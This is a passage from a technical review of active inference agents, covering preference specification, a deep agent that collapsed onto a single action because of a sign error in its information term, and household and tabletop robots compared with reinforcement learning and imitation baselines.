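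Torresan and colleagues trace the failures to risk. An agent that has rarely tried a plan does not know where it leads, so it spreads its prediction over many tiles. This spread-out prediction is closer to a sharply peaked preference than a confident prediction of the wrong tile is. If the preferences give the target tile a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight 0.01, a confident prediction of the target has a risk of 0.08 nats, a confident prediction of any other tile has a risk of 4.61 nats, and a uniform prediction over all nine tiles has a risk of 1.91 nats.

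When the destination is the only goal, the agent applies the same preferences to all four moves, so even a successful plan spends the first three on tiles the agent does not prefer.

| Plan | Total risk, destination only | Total risk, hard intermediate goals |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, follows the intended route | 13.90 | 0.33 |
| Untried, every tile equally likely at each step | 7.62 | 7.62 |
| Familiar, never on a target tile | 18.42 | 18.42 |

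The untried plan scores better than the successful one when the agent's only goal is the destination, but much worse when the agent has intermediate goals. The same arithmetic may explain why the agent ran into trouble after it had succeeded. At first, every plan is unfamiliar and scores about the same. As the agent learns where the successful routes lead, their risk rises, and some untried plans begin to look better. In the experiment, when the agent had no intermediate goals, risk did rise for about the first 60 episodes.

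Two other parts of the agent reduced this problem. The agent also scores each plan by its variational free energy, which is high for plans with very uncertain predictions. It then picks its next action by the pooled probability of all the plans that begin with that action. The six successful plans all begin with a move down or right, so together they could outweigh a failing plan that was more probable than any one of them. Torresan and colleagues conclude that only this pooling kept the agents from failing completely. The pull towards untried plans also weakens as the agent follows them and learns where they lead.

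They recommend softer goals to limit the problem when intermediate goals are unavailable. Their results give this little support, because the agents with soft goals had the deeper drop. The arithmetic doesn't support it in general either. If the preferences were completely flat, the untried plan in the table would have zero risk and the successful plan 8.79 nats.

Torresan and colleagues also compare these choices with those in reinforcement learning. Hard goals correspond to rewards that arrive rarely, soft goals to rewards that arrive often, and intermediate goals to reward shaping, the practice of adding small rewards along the way. They conclude that specifying preferences amounts to designing a reward function. In the grid, however, a planner that maximised expected log-preference would differ from an active-inference agent because it would give no bonus to a plan for having an unknown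 outcome.

### Preferences that no state can produce

In the grid, the agent always saw which tile it was on, so it made no difference whether its preferences covered tiles or observations of tiles. It matters when observations are noisy. Suppose a robot's sensor detects food with probability 0.9 in a well-stocked room and 0.2 in an almost empty one. If the robot gives the stocked room a probability of x, it expects to detect food with probability

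0.9x + 0.2(1 − x)

which lies between 0.2 and 0.9 for every possible x. A designer who wants the robot to detect food with probability 0.99 has asked for something that no belief about the two rooms can yield. Solving for x gives 1.13 for the stocked room and −0.13 for the other, which are not probabilities.

Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, state the general condition that preferences over observations must equal the likelihood table A multiplied by some valid preferences over states. In their example, each of two states produces its matching observation 60 per cent of the time, and the designer prefers the two observations with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The implied preferences over states are 2 and −1, which are not valid probabilities. The designer can choose any preferences over observations only when each state always produces its own observation.

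An agent can still work with an incoherent preference. A robot with only the 0.99 preference over observations can still compute risk. A plan that leads to the stocked room has a risk of 0.14 nats, the lowest the robot can reach. Champion and colleagues say that programs using one kind of preference can plan perfectly well. The conflict arises when a designer needs preferences over both states and observations in the same agent, or relies on proofs in which the different formulas for expected free energy are versions of one quantity.

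Preferences over states and preferences over observations give the same plan different scores, even when the two are coherent. Suppose the designer prefers the stocked room with probability 0.9, which implies detecting food with probability 0.83. A plan certain to reach the stocked room then has a risk of 0.105 nats measured over rooms and 0.020 nats measured over observations. Champion and colleagues leave open how much this difference changes behaviour. They consider preferences over states safer, because these always have a coherent counterpart in observations. But an agent that learns its own states with a neural network may learn states its designer can't interpret, so preferences over observations may be the only practical choice.

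They also recommend treating the preferences as a target distribution, separate from the agent's forecast of what will happen. Otherwise, readers can easily confuse an observation's probability with its desirability, since the literature often writes both as P(o). *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes a related method, control as inference, that separates preferences from forecasts more fully. This method keeps an accurate model of the world and infers which actions would be probable if the agent had obtained a high reward, whereas active inference writes the goal into the model's priors.

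### Staying near one food source

An agent can also become strongly attached to a place that its preferences treat like any other. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) put agents in a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Every step used one unit of energy, a meal added 15, and an agent could store at most 30. At each step, a full source had a 20 per cent chance of emptying and an empty one had a 20 per cent chance of refilling. An agent could tell whether a source held food only by standing on it. Anywhere else, its reading for that source was equally likely to be "full" or "empty".

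The active-inference agent had preferences over its position and energy. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote made these preferences as neutral as they could. They gave every state the same preference except zero energy, which meant death and had a preference of one in a million. The agent planned by sophisticated inference, and a parameter d controlled how strictly it chose the best-scoring action.

They compared it with an agent built on the maximum occupancy principle, which Moreno-Bote helped to develop. This agent has no preference distribution and tries to keep its future actions as varied as possible, measured by their entropy. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes food under this principle as a means of continuing to explore, which reverses the usual view that exploration is a means of finding food. A dead agent in the grid can only stay where it is, so its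 actions have no entropy. The occupancy agent therefore avoids starving without being instructed to.

The occupancy agent visited both sources in 94 per cent of episodes. It roamed when it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less. With d set to 10, the active-inference agent spent 99.8 per cent of its time on a single source and lived longest, for an average of 4,883 steps. With d set to 0.5, it explored most of the grid and lived for an average of 539 steps. With d set to 0.8, the two agents had about the same lifespan and chose their actions with about the same randomness. The occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the sources per 1,000 steps, compared with 3.8 for the active-inference agent, and stood on a source 26 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent.

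The agent needs food to avoid death, but it stays on the source when it is full because of the ambiguity term. Standing on a source makes its reading certain instead of 50/50, which lowers the score by ln 2 = 0.69 nats at every step. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote describe this as seeking observations that reduce uncertainty, and they expect such an agent to explore widely in a world with uncertainty in many places. But ambiguity, as they compute it, depends only on where the agent stands. The reduction is 0.69 nats whether or not the agent already knows that the source is full, so the term rewards clear readings even when the agent learns nothing from them.

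The neutral preferences also left one consequential number to choose, the total cost that the planner assigns to death. Death is permanent, so a preference of one in a million implies paying 13.8 nats at every later step. Since the agent discounts each further step by one per cent, these add up to about 1,382. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tried three values:

- With a cost of 0, all but the strictest agents rated being nearly dead above being full, so they had a reason to starve. This is presumably because every living step adds ambiguity to the total, and death stops the count.
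- With a cost of 100, the agents avoided death and still explored. The researchers used this value for their main results.
- With a cost of 1,382, the agents lived far longer but kept to a much smaller part of the grid.

A cost of 100 corresponds to a preference for death of 0.37, on a scale where every other state has 1. The agents in the main comparison therefore penalised death far less than their stated preference of one in a million implies. This weaker penalty probably made the active-inference agent less cautious, so it does not explain why that agent travelled less than its rival. The mismatch shows how a planner can contradict its own preference distribution when a designer has to enter the same goal in two places.

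It is debatable whether the occupancy agent really does without preferences. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote cite Alex Kiefer's argument that the two approaches differ mainly in whether the constraint that keeps the agent alive is explicit or implicit. In the grid, the designers imposed this constraint by allowing a dead agent only one action. If they had let the occupancy agent keep moving with no energy, it would have had no reason to eat. The only obvious way to give it another goal, such as guarding one of the sources, is to change which actions are available where.

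## A deep-learning agent that settled on one action

The agents in the small grids used tables that a designer could fill in by hand. Such tables are impractical for an agent that sees its world as an image, because even a black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels can take 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ forms. Deep active inference replaces the tables with neural networks, which learn the hidden states and most of the probabilities from data, but the designer still chooses the formula for expected free energy. Champion, Grześ and colleagues reported in *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) that one such agent chose "down" almost every time, although its formula should have made it curious.

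### Networks in place of tables

| Network | Input | Output | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Image | Gaussian belief about the hidden state | Calculating the belief from the tables |
| Decoder | Hidden state | Probability for each pixel | A, the likelihood |
| Transition network | Hidden state and action | Gaussian forecast of the next hidden state | B, the transitions |
| Critic | Hidden state | Predicted expected free energy of each action | Scoring every policy |
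| Policy network | Hidden state | Probability of each action | Converting the scores into probabilities |

The encoder, decoder and transition network learn together by lowering variational free energy on stored experience. The decoder learns to reproduce the image from the encoder's belief, and the transition network learns to predict the belief the encoder will form from the next image. The critic learns separately. After each step, it moves its prediction towards the expected free energy of that step plus a discounted prediction for the next one, so the agent doesn't have to score whole sequences of actions.

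An active-inference agent built with neural networks still needs a specified goal. Ueltzhöffer (2017), in *Deep Active Inference*, trained an agent on the mountain-car problem by reserving one dimension of the hidden state for the car's position and fixing the forecast of that dimension at the target. Champion and colleagues object that a designer would have to rebuild such a model for every task. In Pac-Man, for example, it is unclear how to write the goal of eating dots and avoiding ghosts into the hidden state of a program whose only input is the screen. Champion and colleagues instead used Da Costa and colleagues' formula to convert the reward r into preferences, writing ψ for the weight on the reward.

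### Sorting shapes

The task uses dSprites, a collection of images that each show a square, an ellipse or a heart. The agent has to move squares to the bottom left corner and the other shapes to the bottom right. Each of its four actions moves the shape eight positions up, down, left or right. The agent receives its reward when the shape crosses the bottom edge. The reward is highest at the correct corner, zero in the middle and negative on the wrong side. If the shape has not crossed after 50 actions, the trial ends with a reward of −1.

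Champion and colleagues built their agent one network at a time so they could locate any fault. The first version had only an encoder and a decoder, and the second added the transition network. Both learned to generate accurate images, but they acted at random and collected a total reward of about −7,000 over 500,000 training iterations. A deep Q-network (DQN), a standard reinforcement-learning program that predicts the future reward of each action, collected about 50,000.

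The third version added the critic. Its main formula for the expected free energy of a step was

G = KL( forecast ‖ belief ) − ψr

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the forecast comes from the transition network, and the belief is what the encoder infers from the image that actually follows. Three other formulas changed the first term, which was meant to represent information gain, and a fifth dropped it so that the agent only maximised reward. The researchers combined each formula with three ways of choosing actions: taking the best action according to the critic, sampling from a softmax, and ε-greedy selection, which takes the best action except for a share of random ones that shrinks during training.

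The reward-only agent solved the task with best-action and ε-greedy selection but failed with softmax sampling, perhaps because the critic's values were so close together that the agent chose almost at random. The agents using the other four formulas failed with every selection rule.

The fourth version added the policy network, and 14 of its 15 combinations crashed when their free energy stopped being a valid number. The remaining combination was designed to maximise reward but did no better than chance. We can learn little about the formulas from these failures, so the useful comparison is between the agents of the third version.

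### How "down" won

The agent that minimised expected free energy soon chose "down" with near certainty, while the reward-only agent kept using "left" and "right" to steer shapes to their corners. Champion and colleagues fed 5,000 combinations of states and actions through each agent's transition network. The reward-only agent's network made confident forecasts for all of them, while the other agent's network did so only for "down".

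They infer that the agent settled on one action because of a feedback loop. The information term is small when the forecast agrees with the encoder. When the agent takes an action often, it collects more training data about that action, so the transition network predicts the results better. The information term for that action then shrinks, which gives the agent more reason to choose it again. The agent collects little data about the other actions, so its forecasts for them stay poor.

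The loop could have favoured any action, but "down" earns the most reward for an agent that sticks to one action. An agent that always presses "down" crosses the bottom edge wherever the shape is. Shapes start on the left as often as on the right, so its average reward is zero. An agent that always presses "up", "left" or "right" never crosses the edge and gets −1 every time. The information term penalised poor predictions, which turned the agent into something close to a surprise minimiser, although Seth and colleagues had offered information gain as the reason an agent would leave a dark room.

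To check that the information term was responsible, the researchers trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 iterations and then added 1, 5, 15, 25 or 50 per cent of the term. Even 1 per cent sharply reduced the reward the agent collected. The agents had learned useful behaviour and tried more than one action before the term was added, so a shortage of early data cannot fully explain the failure.

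The size of the term may explain it. When two Gaussians have the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by d, the divergence between them is d²/2σ². If the forecast for one dimension of the hidden state is off by 0.1 and both networks give a standard deviation of 0.01, the divergence is 50 nats. One per cent of that is 0.5, from a single dimension, whereas a perfectly sorted shape earns a reward of only about 1.

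### More weight on the reward

*Neural Computation* published a revised version, *Deconstructing Deep Active Inference*, online in October 2024 and in its November issue. Champion and colleagues dropped the agent with the policy network and added two more reinforcement-learning programs, PPO and A2C, for comparison. With ε-greedy selection, the reward-only agent outperformed these and the DQN, which had beaten it in 2023. The agent's encoder and transition network therefore did not prevent it from solving the task.

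The revised version also tested what happens when the reward counts for more. A score of 1.0 appears to be the best possible.

| Reward weight ψ | Reward only | Expected free energy | Reward only, deeper critic | Expected free energy, deeper critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.02 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

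The ordinary critic had trouble predicting such large numbers, so even the reward-only agent got worse as the weight rose. A critic with more layers fixed this, and the agent that minimised expected free energy then nearly solved the task. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 affects the choice of action in the same way as keeping 0.1 per cent of the information term, so these results fit the earlier test, in which 1 per cent was still too much. With the deeper critic, the information term never improved on reward alone, and the agent succeeded only when the term was too small to matter much.

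### The sign of the information term

An agent that uses the standard form of information gain, as in *Active inference and deep generative modeling for cognitive ultrasound* (2024), picks the action it expects to change its beliefs most. If every action is equally noisy, this is the action whose next observation is hardest to predict. The agent that pressed "down" instead chose the action whose next observation was easiest to predict.

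An example shows how the formulas differ. Suppose an action leaves two hidden states equally probable, and the next image raises the agent's belief in one of them to 0.99, a change of 0.64 nats. Suppose the agent predicts the result of a second action exactly. It learns nothing from that result, so every formula gives the second action an information term of zero. Because the agent prefers low scores, it is curious only if the first action scores below zero.

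| Information term in G | Value for the informative action | Action it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: minus KL( belief ‖ forecast ) | −0.64 | Informative |
| Main formula: KL( forecast ‖ belief ) | 1.61 | Predictable |
| Same divergence, reversed | 0.64 | Predictable |
| Entropy of belief minus entropy of forecast | −0.64 | Informative |
| Entropy of forecast minus entropy of belief | 0.64 | Predictable |

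The sign in the main formula comes from a substitution. Champion and colleagues began with Thomas Parr and Friston's 2019 definition of expected free energy, whose information term averages ln Q(s) − ln P(s | o), where Q(s) is the forecast and P(s | o) is the belief after an observation. This term equals minus the information gain if that belief follows from the forecast by Bayes' rule and the average is over matching pairs of states and observations. Champion and colleagues replaced P(s | o) with the encoder's belief about the image that actually arrived, but still averaged over states from the forecast. This makes the term a divergence, which can never be negative, so any mismatch between the forecast and the encoder's belief adds a penalty.

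They found a related problem in the 2019 definition itself, using small tables instead of networks. When the forecast equalled the model's prior over states, the information term fell towards zero as observations became uninformative, as it should. When the forecast and the prior differed, the term could become strongly negative. Suppose the prior gives two states probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the forecast gives them 0.1 and 0.9, and the observation reveals nothing. The information gain should be zero, but the formula gives −1.76 nats.

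In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion and colleagues propose a fix. They use a single distribution to compute both the forecast and the belief that would follow each possible observation, so the expected gain cannot be negative. They write that this keeps the agent exploring. However, the 2024 version of the deep-agent paper describes the right formula for deep active inference as an open question.

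The evidence suggests that the agent failed more because of its formula than because of the theory or the training. Wei found that information gain can help a planner, but that result applies to the standard term, which the failed agent did not compute. Training made the failure worse by giving the network data about the action it already predicted best. The theory is partly responsible because its literature switches between formulas that are equivalent only under exact inference. A designer who substitutes a network's output can therefore reverse the meaning of a term without noticing.

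The agent that used the first entropy formula also failed, which complicates this diagnosis because that formula has the right sign in the example. With ε-greedy selection, its networks crashed about halfway through training, and Champion and colleagues report results with larger reward weights only for the main formula. A stable agent with the right sign and a suitable reward weight would better test whether curiosity helps in this task.

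The printed equations contain another sign problem. An agent that minimises expected free energy should look ahead to the next action with the lowest score, but the equations in both versions of the paper take the maximum. In the 2023 text, the agent also chooses the action with the highest expected free energy. The 2024 text changes this to the lowest. The reward-only agent learned the task with the same equations, so these are probably errors in the text rather than the code.

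### Deep agents that solved their tasks

Champion and colleagues took the shape-sorting task from *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (Fountas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020), whose agent had solved it. That agent has no critic and uses Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a policy network, which simulates possible sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. In *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021), Champion, Bowman and Grześ reran this agent and found that it solved up to 84.1 per cent of the task. Their own agent, which used tables and could not take images as input, solved 96.9 per cent of a simplified version.

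Fountas and colleagues compared agents with and without the information terms. All collected similar rewards, but those with the terms explored more and predicted rewards better. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether the full formula has any advantage over reward alone when reward is the goal. They intended active inference mainly as a model of biological cognition.

The formula published by Fountas and colleagues rewards the agent for learning about the hidden state, with the standard sign. Champion and colleagues found that the program Fountas and colleagues posted has a minus where the formula has a plus, so it penalises that learning. The other information term, for learning about the network's parameters, is a difference between two entropies. The program estimates both in the same way, so their difference should average zero and add only noise. One of the program's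 authors told Champion and colleagues that the posted code was not the code behind the published experiments, so these errors may not have affected the original results. The 2021 rerun apparently used a copy of the posted code. If so, the agent that solved 84.1 per cent of the task also had a reversed information term, and a reversed sign alone is not enough to make an agent settle on one action.

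The two agents differ in several other ways that could explain why only one settled on one action. For example, the posted program multiplies the preference term by ten and plans several steps ahead when tested. It also removes actions that cancel each other out, such as a move left followed by a move right, which requires the programmer to know how the actions work. Neither team tested these differences separately.

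Beren Millidge's agent in *Deep Active Inference as Variational Policy Gradients* (2019) learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. According to Champion and colleagues, its program computes the information term as the squared difference between the predicted and actual observations and adds it, again as a penalty for poor prediction. The penalty may have done little harm here because a balanced pole is easier to predict than a falling one, much as a low stack of blocks was more familiar to the surprise-minimising Tetris player.

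Schneider (2021), in *Active Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, reported benefits from information-seeking in simulated tasks where a robot did not know all the physical properties of the objects it handled. Researchers have since applied deep active inference to real robots, which Murata discussed in a March 2026 talk, *Deep Active Inference for Real-World Robotic Systems*. In a 2022 paper, Schneider and colleagues had the agent maximise reward plus β times the information gain about its model's parameters. The information gain then has the correct sign, and the designer can set its weight directly. But as Champion and colleagues point out, the link between this objective and expected free energy depends on the agent observing the states and rewards directly. An agent that has to infer hidden states from images does not observe them directly.

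## Household and tabletop robots built on active inference

Champion and colleagues' agent had to learn what its actions did while it was choosing among them, so it learned mostly about the action "down". Two robots from 2025 avoid this problem because each has a model before it starts work. In *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (July 2025), Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues at the company VERSES describe a simulated household robot whose model they wrote mostly by hand. In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025), Fujii and Murata instead trained a real tabletop arm's model on human demonstrations.

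### A household robot with a hand-written model

The household robot performs three standard tasks in Habitat, a simulator of furnished apartments. In TidyHouse, it moves five objects to new places, mostly on open surfaces. In PrepareGroceries, it moves two objects from an open fridge to the counter and one from the counter to the fridge. In SetTable, it fetches a bowl from a closed drawer and an apple from a closed fridge. The robot has wheels, a seven-joint arm and a gripper. It receives the start and target coordinates of every object, so it doesn't have to search for them.

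The model has several levels, and an action chosen at one level becomes a preference at the level below. The top level uses discrete states, like the frozen-lake agent, and selects the next skill. A second discrete model selects the direction of approach to an object. A continuous controller at the bottom level moves the wheels and arm together.

| Part of the model | What the designers wrote |
|---|---|
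| States at the top level | Robot at the pick location, the place location or elsewhere; object in the gripper or in a receptacle |
| Skills | Move, Pick, Place, PickFromFridge and PickFromDrawer, each a fixed sequence of goals for the arm and base |
| Conditions within and between skills | Move ends within 0.8 metres and 0.3 radians of its target; the gripper closes only when it is near enough |
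| Preferences | Each object at its target; at lower levels, the positions that the current skill requires |
| Retries | A set of approach directions for picking and placing |
| Control settings | How strongly goals attract and obstacles repel, and how much the arm's errors move the base |

The designers scripted the steps within each skill. In PickFromDrawer, for example, the gripper grasps the handle, pulls the drawer open in a straight line, picks up the object and pushes the drawer shut. They did not script the order of the skills. The top level links picking to the pick location and placing to the place location, so a plan that delivers the object has to include the right moves. Pezzato and colleagues give no numerical values for the preferences.

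The robot plans its routes with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, rather than with active inference. A* uses a floor map that the simulator supplies, but the robot builds a three-dimensional map of obstacles from its own cameras and updates it by variational inference. The controller represents a goal as an expected movement towards it, as in the 2019 arm controller that misjudged its own position. If the arm can't reach an object, the arm's remaining prediction error also drives the wheels, so the robot rolls closer.

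The robot recovers from mistakes at two levels. If an object slips from the gripper, the sensor reading changes and the top level revises its belief that the robot is holding the object. The best plan then includes picking it up again, whereas a robot with a fixed list of steps would continue to the table with an empty gripper. If a pick or place fails, the approach model switches to another direction.

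Recovery matters because a stage counts as a success only if every earlier stage succeeded. If each of TidyHouse's ten stages had a 90 per cent chance of success, the robot would finish the task only 35 per cent of the time. One retry per stage, with the same chance of success, would raise this to 90 per cent.

### How well the household robot did

The main baseline comes from Gu, Chaplot and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement*. They trained a separate reinforcement-learning policy for each skill, using 100 million simulated steps for each, and ran the skills in a fixed order. VERSES also published results in a blog post, *Real World Intelligence*, with higher figures than those in the research paper.

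| Task | Active inference, research paper | Active inference, company blog | Multi-skill reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TidyHouse | 72.5% | 76% | 71% |
| PrepareGroceries | 77% | 83% | 64% |
| SetTable | 50% | 56% | 29% |
| Stated average | 66.5% | 66.5% | 54.7% |

The blog's three figures average 71.7 per cent, so its table seems to combine new results with the paper's old average. Its headline claim of "up to 93% better performance" refers to the relative increase from 29 to 56 per cent in SetTable. The paper reports 50 per cent instead of 56, which makes the increase 72 per cent.

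Two other baselines did worse. In Gu and colleagues' tests, a single policy trained on each whole task succeeded only 1.8 per cent of the time on average. VERSES's *Why Learn if You Can Infer* reports that a conventional planner with perfect knowledge of the scene also did worse in TidyHouse and PrepareGroceries, and could not attempt SetTable.

The lead of 1.5 percentage points in TidyHouse could be chance. The lead of 21 points in SetTable is too large to be chance, but this task also involves a closed drawer and fridge, and the active-inference robot received data from the simulator on whether they were open. The learned skills used only depth images, joint readings and coordinates, without the floor map, and had been trained in other apartments. They averaged 71.2 per cent in furniture layouts used in their training, above the active-inference robot's average, but only 55.0 per cent in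 a new layout.

Pezzato and colleagues did not test the learned skills with a planner that retries. Much of their robot's advantage could therefore come from retrying, which an engineer could also program as an ordinary rule. The comparison still shows that a hand-written model can compete with skills learned over hundreds of millions of practice steps when its designers know the task well. Pezzato and colleagues instead tuned each skill by hand over a few episodes.

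### A tabletop arm that learned from demonstrations

Fujii and Murata's robot is a real arm with six degrees of freedom, including its gripper. It works at a table with a dish, a pot with a lid, a pan and one or two coloured balls. A camera opposite the arm supplies small images. To collect training data, people steered the arm through eight kinds of movement, such as moving a ball from the dish to the pan. The researchers then trained three networks:

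- The **world model** predicts camera images from hidden states. Slow states are meant to track lasting facts, such as where the balls and lid are, and fast states track details that change from moment to moment.
- The **action model** compresses ten seconds of movement into one of 64 codes, called abstract actions. It can also turn a code back into joint angles for the arm to follow.
- The **abstract world model** predicts, in a single jump, the slow state that will follow an abstract action. It learns from outcomes that the world model has imagined, so it can inherit that model's mistakes.

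A person sets the goal by supplying a picture of the finished scene. The preference distribution is a Gaussian centred on this picture, and the score of an abstract action is

G = γ × (expected squared difference from the goal picture) − information gain about the hidden state

γ is the precision of the preference. The robot scores all 64 abstract actions and carries out the one with the lowest G. Information gain has its standard sign here, unlike in the agent that settled on "down".

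Fujii and Murata compared the full system with two reduced versions and a diffusion policy, a network that learns to imitate demonstrations by turning random noise into movements.

| Success rate | Red ball | Blue ball | Opening the lid | Closing the lid | All 164 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61.4% | 74.3% | 75.0% | 100% | 70.7% |
| No separate slow and fast states | 41.4% | 51.4% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 51.2% |
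| No abstract world model | 40.0% | 21.4% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 37.2% |
| Diffusion policy | 18.6% | 25.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 24.4% |

Scoring all 64 actions took 2.37 milliseconds, compared with 71.8 when the world model predicted every step in turn. Either is fast enough for a robot that chooses once every ten seconds, but the difference would matter more for longer plans. Scoring all 4,096 possible pairs of abstract actions would take about 0.15 seconds instead of 4.6 if the time grew in proportion. In these trials, the single jump was more useful for its accuracy than its speed, since the version without it made more inconsistent predictions and succeeded about half as often.

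Each trial lasted only as long as one abstract action, so it tested a single choice and gave the robot no time to recover from a mistake. The advantage over imitation nearly disappeared on CALVIN, a larger simulated benchmark, where the system succeeded in 37.5 per cent of trials and the diffusion policy in 34.8 per cent. The system succeeded in 93.8 per cent of drawer trials, compared with 68.3 per cent for the diffusion policy. It never switched a light bulb on or off, which the diffusion policy did in 52.6 per cent of trials, possibly because a bulb changes too little of the picture to have much effect on the squared difference.

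### When the robot opens the lid

To test exploration, Fujii and Murata put the blue ball in the pan and closed the pot's lid, so the robot could not see whether the red ball was in the pot. They then compared the scores for moving the blue ball to the dish, which served the goal, and for opening the lid, which would reveal what was in the pot.

| Preference precision γ | G for moving the blue ball | G for opening the lid | What the robot did |
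|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42,100 | 145,000 | Moved the ball |
| 0.0001 | −4.67 | −6.11 | Opened the lid |

These scores imply an expected squared difference of about 421 for moving the ball and 1,450 for opening the lid. The information gain is about 4.7 nats for moving the ball and 6.3 for opening the lid. If the predictions are otherwise the same, the robot switches from moving the ball to opening the lid when γ falls below about 0.0015, because the extra information then outweighs the worse match to the goal picture.

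The robot explored because the researchers had made its goal a million times weaker. At the lower setting, the goal picture changes the comparison by only 0.1 nats. Opening the lid did not help move the blue ball, so this is an example of the problem Wei warned about, in which information gain draws an agent away from its reward. Fujii and Murata acknowledge that they set the precision by hand and did not test whether exploring helps the robot complete a task. A better test would hide the ball the robot has to move.

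### Moving one ball with each design

Suppose a robot of each design has to move a ball from a dish to a pan. In the hand-written design, the preferred state is "ball in the pan", and the plan is to move to the dish, pick up the ball, move to the pan and place it there. VERSES says it built the possibility that actions can fail into its robot. The probability of failure is easy to get wrong.

Suppose the gripper sensor gives a false reading 5 per cent of the time, and it reads "empty" after the robot tries to pick up the ball. If the designer gave picking a 90 per cent chance of success, the robot's belief that it is holding the ball falls to 0.32, and it tries again. If the designer optimistically wrote 99.9 per cent, the belief is still 0.98, and the robot carries an empty gripper to the pan. Two more "empty" readings would bring the belief below one half. If the designer wrote 100 per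 cent, the robot would go on believing it held the ball however many "empty" readings it received.

A mistake in the preferences could keep the robot from starting the task. If the designer specified "ball in a receptacle" without naming the pan, the ball in the dish would already satisfy the preference. The robot could then do best by leaving it there, much like an agent that stays in a dark room.

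In the learned design, a person supplies a picture of the ball in the pan, and the error is more likely to be in the predicted outcome of an action. Fujii and Murata found such an error in a test with only a blue ball on the table, where the model predicted that moving a ball from the pot to the pan would leave red balls on both the dish and the pan. Nobody had demonstrated that movement with an empty pot, so the model had not learned that it would achieve nothing. In the ball task, a similar error could lead the model to predict that reaching into the empty pot would produce the goal picture. The robot would then close its gripper on nothing, move it to the pan and open it. Most of the real failures involved false predictions of this general kind.

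The two errors need different repairs. A designer who finds the overconfident 99.9 per cent can replace it with a better number. The learned model has no single entry to correct, so the researchers would probably have to record demonstrations with an empty pot and retrain the networks.

The hand-written model is easier to correct, but it cannot represent anything its designer left out. If someone moved the ball into the covered pot, the household design would still list the ball's location as the dish. Its retry model would try one approach direction after another, because it doesn't include the possibility that the ball is elsewhere. The learned design can represent uncertainty about the pot, though whether it lifts the lid depends on γ.

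### Active inference among the robots of 2026

Most robot learning uses methods other than active inference. The best known are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *ActiveScale* (2026) uses one of them, π0.5, as its state-of-the-art comparison. World models are also attracting researchers and investors. *A Step Toward World Models* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 50 representative systems for robotic manipulation, none of them an active-inference agent, and reports that researchers still disagree about what counts as a world model. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted by O'Brien (2026) in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, defines a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Fujii and Murata's networks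 fit that definition, so their robot differs from other systems with world models in how it scores those consequences.

Some robotics methods outside active inference also treat action as probabilistic inference. NeuroAI Lab's *Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction* introduces PsiBorg, a large model trained on internet videos, robot videos and recordings that pair images with robot actions. PsiBorg converts these into tokens, small units of data, and learns to predict some tokens from others. Given the current image and a picture of the goal, it estimates how far away the goal is in time, then predicts the next stretch of movement. It can also simulate what an action will do. NeuroAI Lab reports that PsiBorg generalises well to new objects and scenes, but has so far published videos rather than success rates.

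Fujii and Murata's robot and PsiBorg both take an image as their goal but use it differently. PsiBorg predicts, based on its training data, which movements would lead to the image. It has no preference distribution whose precision must be set, and no separate term that rewards gaining information. The designer therefore has fewer parameters to get wrong, but no direct way to make the robot explore more.

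The strongest reason to keep working on active inference is the curiosity it gives robots, because mainstream robots still struggle to find hidden objects. *ActiveArena* (2026) tested robots on eight real-world tasks that required them to open containers or move obstacles to find an object, then put it in a basket. π0.5 succeeded in 23.8 per cent of trials, and the best system in 55.6 per cent. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, de Vries (2026) argues that a robot with a single number for novelty can detect that it is uncertain but not what it is uncertain about, whereas a robot with explicit probabilities can work out which action would resolve the uncertainty. For example, a robot footballer that cannot see the ball would move to get a better view before deciding where to run.

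Other researchers are working on the same problem without expected free energy. *ActiveWAM* (2026) describes a learned model that controls which visual evidence the robot collects next and which it keeps in memory. *From Passive Execution to Active Exploration* (2026) uses a software agent that looks through the layers of a cabinet and revises its plan after each look. Active inference has a principled formula for valuing information, but a learned system achieved the best result on hidden objects in *ActiveArena*. Fujii and Murata's robot has not yet been tested on a task that requires it to search for an object.

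De Vries also makes an engineering case. In the design he proposes, many small computations exchange messages, so a robot could stop calculating at any moment and act on its best current belief, or carry on after losing a sensor. Perception, planning and control would share one objective, so engineers would not have to join separate modules. But he offers no benchmark comparisons and concedes that the engineering case "remains largely unvalidated". The evidence comes from small experiments, the software tools are immature, and few engineers have the necessary training.

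Like Sajid and colleagues, de Vries argues that active inference avoids a separate layer of reward design, but specifying preferences can still take considerable work, as it did for both robots. VERSES's designers wrote a hierarchy of goals, and Fujii and Murata had to choose a precision that determined whether their robot would look in the pot. The household robot also does not rely on a single objective, since it combines active inference with A* and scripted skills.

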